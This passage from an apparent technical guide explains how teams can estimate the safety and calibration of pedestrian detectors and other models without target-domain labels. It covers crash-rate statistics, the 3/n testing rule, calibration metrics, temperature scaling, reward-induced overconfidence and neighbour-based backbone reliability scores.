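Crash statistics have a similar problem. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver has crashed once in 100. Comparing the first figure with the rate for a driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles makes the driverless car look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, even though its rate is the same. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

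### How much failure-free testing a budget requires

Suppose the detector's true rate of harmful errors is *f* per encounter and the team tests it on *n* independent encounters. The chance that it makes no harmful error in any of them is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If the test is clean, the team can ask how high *f* could be before a clean result became implausible. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so

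*f* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. A budget of one miss per million encounters therefore needs about three million encounters without a miss. A detector exactly at the limit would pass such a test only 5% of the time, and a worse one less often. This does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being within budget.

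A team can require fewer error-free encounters if it accepts less certainty. Kalra and Paddock say in *Driving to Safety* that the car industry sometimes uses a 50% confidence level for components. At that level, about 700,000 error-free encounters are enough, but a detector with an error rate exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of passing.

Three million is also the minimum, because it assumes no misses. With one miss, the team needs about 4.7 million encounters to support the same claim, and with two, about 6.3 million. Even a good detector can easily fail a test that allows no misses. If its miss rate is one-tenth of the budget, it still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in three million encounters.

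If engineers retrain the detector after a miss, the count has to restart from zero, because the earlier clean encounters tested a different model. The team should also fix the size of the test in advance and report every run. If it repeats the test on fresh encounters until one run is clean, a detector exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing within ten runs, compared with 5% for a single run.

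The 3/*n* rule assumes that the encounters are independent and that they resemble those the car will meet. Both assumptions are easy to break in driving. Three million encounters on the same ten streets are not independent, because they contain many repeats of the same crossings, shadows and commuters. If only 5% of the test encounters are at night, the team has 150,000 clean night-time encounters, which support a bound of one miss in 50,000. That is 20 times looser than the budget, and the woman in Tempe died at night. To meet the budget at night, the team needs three million clean night-time encounters.

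Splitting the budget between two safeguards can still require millions of test encounters. If the detector confidently misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a second sensor misses one in 1,000 of those, the car stays within one miss in a million. About 3,000 encounters without a confident miss would support the first figure. Supporting the second takes about 3,000 pedestrians whom the detector has confidently missed, and at one miss in 1,000, the team would need three million encounters to find them. The team can avoid this only by assuming that the second sensor does as well on those pedestrians as on everyone else, which would be false if the detector and the sensor shared a blind spot.

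### Why injuries are easier to measure than deaths

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to whole cars, with each mile as a trial. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

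The table gives the miles needed for this and two harder claims, each for three kinds of event.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if no such event happens in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals this | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
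| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is much lower than the others because it assumes perfect driving. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events of any kind, and at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. For the last row, the researchers also required an 80% chance that the test would detect a real improvement of 20%. Detecting an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles instead of 11 billion. They concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough, and that simulation and staged scenarios would have to supplement it but would still leave some uncertainty.

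Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 are almost exactly the distance in the first cell of the table. The company reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023, or 82% fewer. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

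The same miles can be enough to compare injuries but not deaths because chance matters less as counts grow. A count of *N* independent events typically varies by about √*N*, so the relative uncertainty is about 1/√*N*. For 182 crashes that is 7%, and the 95% range is roughly 157 to 210, far below 1,023. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. An equally safe fleet would have none about 5% of the time and six or more about 8% of the time, so a count of deaths could easily make it look much safer or much more dangerous than it is. The size of the difference also matters. If Waymo's cars had been only 5% safer than human drivers, 271 million miles would not have been enough to show the difference in injuries either.

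The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million, counts injured people on all American roads, including freeways. Waymo's 0.67 is only 13% below that. Waymo's own human benchmark counts vehicles in injury crashes on city streets, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the roughly one-third of injury crashes not reported to the police. That benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so a team that uses a national average for its own city could be badly wrong in either direction.

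These are Waymo's own calculations, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US safety organisation, reached a similar result by another method. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, where Waymo had only just started, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was so small that a regulator could have learned almost nothing from that figure alone about whether the cars were safe there.

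Deaths would fall in proportion to injuries if the mix of crashes stayed the same, but a new technology can change the mix. A car that confidently misses a pedestrian may not brake at all, so its few crashes could be unusually severe. Waymo counts serious injuries and deaths together partly because a system that caused deaths but few serious injuries would look safe if only serious injuries were counted. For the detector, the team can count unguarded misses, which are more common than injuries, but it should also record the speed at which each one happens.

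Waymo's crash record comes from city streets in places without much snow, and it combines results from many versions of the software. The results are for complete cars with several kinds of sensor, so they are not evidence that a camera model from another supplier would do as well. The record was also available only after deployment. Waymo decides whether to release a new version using a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the system is safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check that process.

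### Right on average and right every time

Benchmarks for general-purpose models usually report average accuracy over single attempts, but safety-critical use can require many correct answers in a row. A car, for example, may pass 100 pedestrians in one trip through a city centre. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting 100 answers in a row right. To have a 95% chance, it would need to be right about 99.95% of the time.

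For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released on 24 November, Google DeepMind researchers wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The researchers ran 18 models on them repeatedly and compared how often a model was right on a single attempt with how often it was right on every run and variant in a family.

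The five best models were right on 96–98% of single attempts and solved every task family at least once, but on average they got everything right in only 85.8% of families. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. The weakest model's score was 80 percentage points lower for solving a family every time than for solving it at least once.

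Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Giving a vision-language model more time to reason may therefore do little to fix a perception problem, and a moving car has little time available for it.

The scores do not measure the failure rate on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected for difficulty by keeping a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The test is also small for a safety claim. With 136 families, even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 2.2%, by the 3/*n* rule, on the share of such families that a model fails. The test's method is more useful to the assessor than its scores. A team can show its detector the same pedestrian with slight changes in crop, brightness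 or camera angle, and count the encounter as a pass only if the detector is right every time.

### What the team has to work with

When people say that a team must judge a model "without real-world testing", they often mean that the team has no labels from the target setting, though it may have plenty of real inputs. A car maker can drive a camera car around a new city for eight hours a day and, at 30 frames per second, collect about 17 million frames in 20 days, but have no one to mark every pedestrian in them. A hospital can similarly have thousands of archived images from its new scanner, but the correct answer for each patient depends on a biopsy or years of follow-up.

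Unlabelled inputs are still evidence. They show what the new setting looks like, how often the detector's confidence falls below the threshold and where two models disagree, but they don't directly show how often a confident answer is wrong.

A small set of labels can be enough to reject a model, even when the 3/*n* rule shows that it is too small to approve one. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in the new city, 60 randomly chosen labelled encounters have about a 95% chance of including at least one miss. If the detector misses no one in 300 such encounters, the team can put the miss rate below about 1%, which is still 10,000 times the budget of one in a million. Both figures require a random sample. Labelling the cases that look hardest will find more errors per hour of work, but the share of misses among them is not the miss rate on the road.

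The table sets out the kinds of evidence a team may have. Many teams will have more than one of them.

| Evidence | What it permits | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| No data from the target setting | Measuring accuracy and calibration on source data, and scoring how consistently a backbone represents its inputs | How much worse the model will do in the target setting |
| Real target inputs without labels | Finding inputs unlike the source data, comparing the answers of several models, and predicting accuracy | Confident errors that all the models share |
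| Simulated inputs with labels | Staging rare and dangerous encounters thousands of times and counting the misses | Whether the model does as well on real images, or how often such encounters happen |
| A few hundred real target labels | Catching a large fall in accuracy, and checking predictions made from the other evidence | That a rare error is within a strict budget |

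## Checking whether the model's confidence can be trusted

A team with labelled source data can check a model's calibration, and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, before it has any labels from the target setting. The team will usually have to make both measurements itself. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine families of language model, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included a calibration figure.

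### Where the confidence figure comes from

The pedestrian detector's confidence comes directly from its output probability *p*. A language or vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer, but the result can be misleadingly low. For example, a model might give 36% to "yes", 4% to "no" and the rest to other openings such as "It" or "There". *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the answer's probability by the total for the permitted answers, which here gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 90%. For open-ended questions, the model is asked whether its own answer is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is used in the same way.

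Output probabilities are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct when the model reasons in writing first. Once it has written that the answer must be C, the probability of C as the next token is close to 100%, however weak the reasoning was.

Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even when the developer hides the output probabilities. Stated percentages are coarse, though. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers. With such a model, thresholds of 91% and 95% would accept almost the same answers.

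A team can also estimate the model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times and counting how many answers match, so eight matching answers give a confidence of 80%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and it fails if training has made the model give the same answer every time, right or wrong.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can be well calibrated by one of these methods and badly calibrated by another. The team should therefore test the confidence figure that the car or hospital system will use.

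### Two scores on ten answers

Suppose a detector gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and six of them are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers. To calculate it, the team sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin and weights it by the number of answers there:

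ECE = Σ (*n*_bin / *N*) × |share right − average confidence|

For the ten answers, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The ECE does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so the team should also subtract accuracy from average confidence. Here that gives 75% − 60% = 15 percentage points of overconfidence.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *q* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

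Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*q* − *y*)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The ten answers therefore score (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225. A lower score is better, and confident errors raise it the most.

Ten answers are far too few for a real test. In a bin of five answers at 80% confidence, the share that are right typically varies by about 18 percentage points through chance alone. Checking high confidence requires many more answers. By the 3/*n* rule, a team needs about 3,000 answers without an error to support a claim that answers at 99.9% confidence are right that often.

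### Calibrated and still useless

A second detector gives the same ten answers but reports 60% confidence every time. Since 60% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0, which is better than the first detector's 0.15. But its confidence can't help identify the four errors. The car acts on all ten answers, including the four wrong ones, if the threshold is 50%, and the fallback takes over every time if it is 90%.

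The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, detects this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first detector's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the two tie in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 10/2) / 24 = 0.71. For the second detector every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

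AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so it would not change if every figure were halved. The Brier score depends on both calibration and order. The second detector has a perfect ECE, but its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first detector's 0.225.

A well-calibrated detector can also miss many pedestrians, because most patches of road show none. Suppose that 1,000 patches in a million show a pedestrian. A detector answers "no pedestrian" with 99.99% confidence for 999,100 patches, 100 of which do show one. About 99.99% of those answers are right, so they are well calibrated, but the detector has confidently missed 10% of the pedestrians. The team therefore needs to report the share of pedestrians that the detector confidently misses, as well as the ECE.

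### Temperature scaling, and why it can fail after a shift

If a model is overconfident on labelled data, engineers can often correct its confidence without retraining it. The most common method, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number. Applying it to the pedestrian detector takes four steps.

1. The team sets aside labelled source examples that it did not use for training, perhaps a few hundred.
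2. For each example, it takes the score *s* = *w*·*z* + *b* and divides it by a constant *T*, the temperature, before turning it into a probability: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*/*T*)).
3. It looks for the *T* that minimises the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label). An example costs 0.02 if the correct label got 98%, and 3.9 if it got 2%, so confident errors push *T* up.
4. It uses this *T* for every input from then on.

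With *T* = 2, a score of 4 gives 88% confidence instead of 98%. The detector's answers stay the same, because dividing by a positive number can't move a score to the other side of zero. The order of the answers by confidence also stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. A 90% threshold after this correction accepts the same answers as a 98.8% threshold before it. Temperature scaling can make a stated confidence of 90% match 90% accuracy, but it can't improve how well confidence separates this detector's errors from its correct answers.

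The value of *T* reflects how overconfident the model was on the source data. Suppose that answers with a score of 4 were right 88% of the time in California, so *T* = 2 was correct. In fog, answers with the same score might be right only 60% of the time, but the corrected confidence would still be 88%.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested temperature scaling on satellite images. They put simple heads on 16 backbones, fitted the temperature *T* on 400 clean images from each of four datasets, and then added simulated clouds. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For backbones pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. For general-purpose image backbones, it was 0.241 without scaling and 0.251 with it.

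Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the image model EVA by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of image damage. EVA was underconfident on ordinary images, so temperature scaling had increased its confidence. That increased confidence was probably too high once the damage reduced EVA's accuracy.

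A single temperature *T* also applies to every object, so it can't lower the confidence for pedestrians while raising it for lorries. Both corrections may be needed in a new setting. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that detectors there can become overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can differ by type of object, size or region.

Unlabelled target images can help a little. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes methods that give more weight to source examples resembling the target data. These methods still rely on source labels for calibration, so they can miss a fall in accuracy on the target data. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) instead vary *T* for each object, based on how closely its representation resembles those of correctly detected objects in the training data. This calibrated both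 a camera detector and a lidar detector better than standard methods did, with and without a shift. It would probably not help at the invented hospital C, though, because the slides there look familiar even though the shortcut fails.

### How training on rewards can produce overconfidence

After pretraining, developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more probable. Xie, Liu and Yao explain why this can damage calibration. In an invented example, answer A is right for 60% of questions of a certain type and answer B for the other 40%. A model that learns to imitate correct examples does best by giving A a probability of 60% and B 40%, which is calibrated. If the model then earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, answering A 60% of the time and B 40% earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points,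 while always answering A earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, and a team that asks the model the same question ten times will get ten matching answers, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning, tested whether more imitation could repair the damage. After the model was trained on correct answers, some of which it had written itself, its average ECE on seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

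Right-or-wrong rewards also give a model no incentive to state its confidence honestly, because the reward is the same whatever percentage it states. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared this training with training on a reward that includes the Brier score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one set of questions, then tested it on questions of that type and on six other sets.

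| Training | Accuracy, same type | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the familiar type of question, the right-or-wrong reward lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. But the model was still wrong 37% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that states nearly 100% confidence in everything would be expected to have these figures, so the ECE probably fell only because accuracy rose. On the other sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose.

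With the Brier term, a model that states confidence *q* earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If its answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 90% earns −0.27 on average and stating 30% earns 0.09. In general, the model earns the most on average by stating the true chance *p*, which earns *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

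Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), rewarding only correctness left three small models more overconfident than the other rewards tested. Developers also use reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work in which these models often scored confident answers higher, right or wrong.

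### What stated confidence was worth in 2026

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publishing their analysis plan (preregistration). The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard logic questions, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

To vary only the difficulty, the researchers told the models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the age at death and give the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers used official US life tables to find the actual chance. On the hardest version, which required a guess within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance was 9.6%. On the easiest, which allowed 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was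 92.0%. Confidence rose as the question got easier, but only by 46 percentage points, compared with 82 for the actual chance.

Whether a model is overconfident therefore depends partly on the test. A team may find a model underconfident on easy source data, then use it in harder conditions where it is overconfident.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's confidence on unsolved problems. In August, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already settled them or the wording was faulty. The model's average stated chance for the other 87 was 61.7%, and it settled nine (10.3%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513.

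| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09, although nobody could have known in advance to choose 10%. The stated chances still had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were of some use for deciding which conjectures to try first.

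The gap may be larger than it would be on problems chosen by someone else. If the model's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, keeping only those of at least 50% would retain many overestimates and drop many underestimates. The model would look overconfident on the remaining conjectures even if its errors cancelled out across all of them. The study can't show how much of the gap comes from this selection.

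*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) compared 15 models with one human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, mathematics, the exact wording of books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, against 0.105 for the volunteer, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. The volunteer had the best ECE, 0.053.

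A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as confidence. A person or model that is right with frequency *a*, and always gives *a* as its confidence, scores *a*(1 − *a*). This would be 0.143 for Gemini (right 82.7% of the time), 0.182 for Claude (76.0%) and 0.208 for the volunteer (70.5%). Compared with these scores, varying the confidence from question to question helped the volunteer the most and Gemini the least. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, was right 55.3% of the time and scored 0.367. Stating 55% every time would have scored 0.247, so a system would have done better to ignore the model's stated confidence.

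The match between confidence and accuracy also differed sharply between developers in an audit by Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Six models each answered 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents three times. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of its answers were correct, a gap of 15.6 points. For answers given with at least 90% confidence, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a gap of −0.3 points, meaning its average confidence was slightly below its accuracy. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, the gap was 17.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.6 points for Claude Fable 5.

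The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, which made models look more overconfident than they are, and one faulty question created a difference between developers. Sánchez therefore declines to rank the models. The result is still a good reason to test a 90% threshold set for one supplier's model before applying it to another's.

A model's confidence can be least informative when the model relies on a shortcut that fails, such as assuming that older people write more formally. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. When Lee gave no other context, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%. Five of the six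 models were not right more often when they were more confident. The study used only three texts, chosen because they contradict the stereotype, so it can't show how common such failures are.

### What carries over to image perception

Most of these tests used text, but Sánchez also gave models a short quiz on pictures of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same average confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%. But GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 84.3%, so Gemini was wrong about five times as often. A team that uses a vision-language model to describe road scenes should expect similar problems.

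The explanation based on rewards does not apply directly to the pedestrian detector, because its head learns from labelled images. The newer image models that Hekler and colleagues tested were underconfident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094. An older model was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

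When the researchers damaged the photographs, the newer models' accuracy fell, but their ECE also fell, which is an improvement. Their confidence fell less than their accuracy, as in the tests by Michael and colleagues, and this offset some of their initial underconfidence. A falling ECE is therefore not evidence that a model performs well in a new setting.

The advantage disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the models on medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. When they damaged the skin photographs, calibration error rose along with the error rate for every model, including the newer ones. A hospital therefore can't rely on a calibration figure from before fine-tuning, and needs to measure the complete system afterwards.

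Calibration on clean images is also a poor guide for choosing between backbones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 backbones by ECE on clean satellite images and again under moderate cloud. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Ranking each model's answers by confidence also became less useful. Under the heaviest cloud, discarding the least confident 10% of answers barely improved accuracy. The clouds were simulated and the researchers did not fine-tune the backbones, so the exact figures may not apply to a car.

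Detectors that draw boxes around objects also need to be checked for missed objects, because ECE can leave them out. Beemelmanns and colleagues calculate ECE for such a detector by grouping its boxes by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its boxes that match a real object. A missed pedestrian has no box, so a detector could miss half of all pedestrians and still have an ECE of zero. This matters because, in earlier research that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews, most of a detector's errors on a new dataset were misses. In another study covered there, recalibration improved a detector's confidence in fog, but its estimates of object locations still got worse.

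A team without labels from the target city can still test calibration by holding out each of its labelled cities in turn. It fits the temperature on images from the other cities, then measures the ECE, the AUROC and the share of confidently missed pedestrians in the held-out city. This shows how much these measures vary between cities the team has labels for, though a new city may differ more.

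## Scoring a backbone before the task is known

A team can measure calibration only after it has chosen a task and trained a head. A company that supplies one backbone to many customers, or a hospital choosing between several, may want to know before then which inputs a backbone handles badly.

*Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (Park, Julistiono and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score called neighbourhood consistency for use before the task is known. It measures whether several similar backbones place a new image among the same familiar images. It needs no head, unlike methods that compare the answers of finished classifiers. Park, Wang, Ardeshir and Azizan first posted the work in 2023 and presented it at a conference in 2024. The current version, written with Julistiono, adds a way to use the score with a single backbone.

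### What counts as a reliable representation

Park and colleagues define reliability for one image at a time. The representation of an image is reliable if heads for many different tasks do well on that image:

reliability of *x* = (1/|*T*|) Σ (performance on *x* in task *t*)

Here *x* is the image, and the sum runs over every task in the set *T*. The definition assumes the best possible head for each task, so a badly trained head does not worsen the backbone's score.

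One way to measure performance is the negative Brier score, where higher is better. Suppose four heads distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, lamp posts, dogs and traffic signs respectively. For one patch that shows a pedestrian, they give the right answer probabilities of 40%, 95%, 90% and 98%. The average squared error is 0.093, so the reliability is −0.093. For another patch, all four heads give the right answer 70%, so the reliability is −0.090. Because the definition averages over tasks, the two patches are almost equally reliable, even though the car would mistake the first pedestrian for a cyclist. The score can therefore mislead a team that cares about only one task.

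Park and colleagues' other measure is negative entropy, which is higher the closer the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 100%. It ignores the correct answer, so a head that is 99% sure of a wrong answer gets a high score. The Brier score results are the relevant ones for someone worried about confident errors.

### Why the numbers themselves cannot be compared

Engineers often train several ordinary classifiers and treat disagreement between their outputs as a sign of doubt. The same idea fails for representations, because two backbones can represent the same input differently and still lead to the same answer. For example, suppose a backbone turns a patch into just two numbers, (1, 0), and its head has weights (4, 0). The score *w*·*z* is 4, so the detector outputs "pedestrian" with 98% confidence. A second backbone has learned the same space rotated by 90 degrees. It represents the patch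 as (0, 1), its head learns the weights (0, 4), and the output is again "pedestrian" with 98% confidence.

Park and colleagues prove that, however far apart two representations of an image are within the size of the space, there are backbones that produce them and whose best heads agree exactly on every task. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) treats the problem as one of noise. The variation engineers observe between representations is the sum of real differences in what the models learned and arbitrary differences in coordinates, and the arbitrary differences inflate any estimate of uncertainty.

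Rotation does not change which images are close to each other. In MIT News's analogy, cats may be near the south pole of one model's sphere and in the northern hemisphere of another's, but they are next to other cats in both. An image's neighbours can therefore serve as anchors for comparing the two spaces.

Neighbours are an imperfect solution because, as *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) points out, rotation preserves them but uneven stretching can change them. Suppose a test image is at (0, 0), reference image A is at (1, 0) and B is at (0, 2), so A is closer. If another backbone triples the first coordinate, A moves to (3, 0) and B becomes closer. A head can cancel the stretch by dividing one weight by three, so the answers need not change. Some disagreement over neighbours is therefore harmless.

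### Counting shared neighbours

The calculation has five steps.

1. The team collects a set of reference images. Park and colleagues drew 5,000 at random from the pretraining data.
2. It runs the reference images and the test image through each backbone.
3. For each backbone, it lists the *k* reference images whose representations are closest to that of the test image. Park and colleagues used *k* = 100.
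4. For each pair of backbones, it divides the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one of them. This is the overlap, or Jaccard similarity.
5. It averages the overlap over all pairs.

In an example with three backbones and *k* = 4, backbone A's list of reference images is {1, 2, 3, 4}, B's is {1, 2, 3, 5} and C's is {1, 2, 6, 7}.

| Pair | On both lists | On at least one list | Overlap |
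|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| A and C | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| B and C | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The mean is 0.42. The formula printed in the paper divides the sum by the square of the number of backbones instead of by the number of pairs, which gives 1.27/9 = 0.14. For a given set of backbones, this changes the scale of the scores but not the ranking of the images. But the maximum score then depends on the number of backbones. Perfect agreement scores 3/9 = 0.33 with three backbones and 45/100 = 0.45 with ten, which form 45 pairs. The mean is therefore the better measure for comparing ensembles of different sizes.

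A small *k* may leave out the reference image that would make the best anchor, while a large *k* includes images too far away to be useful. In the experiments, the score worked best with *k* at about 100, or 2% of the 5,000 reference images. If two backbones' lists of that length were random, they would share two images on average, for an overlap of about 0.01.

Both that baseline and the score depend on the number of reference images. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) measured shared neighbours between vision and language models with *k* fixed at 10. For the same models, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the evaluation set grew. Scores were comparable across sets when *k* was a constant share of the images. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing *k* and the size of the reference set.

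### What the mathematics guarantees

Park and colleagues prove that a good anchor limits how much the heads can disagree. Suppose that a reference image *r* is close to the test image *x* in every backbone's space. A head whose output changes gradually gives nearly the same answer for *x* as for *r*. If the heads also agree with each other about *r*, they must roughly agree about *x*:

variance of the predictions for *x* ≤ (√2 × *L* × *ε* + *σ*)²

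*L* is the most that any head's output can change per unit of distance, *ε* is the greatest distance between *x* and *r* in any of the spaces, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions for *r*. With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.1 and *σ* = 0.05, the variance is at most (0.141 + 0.05)² = 0.037, so the predictions have a standard deviation of no more than 19 percentage points.

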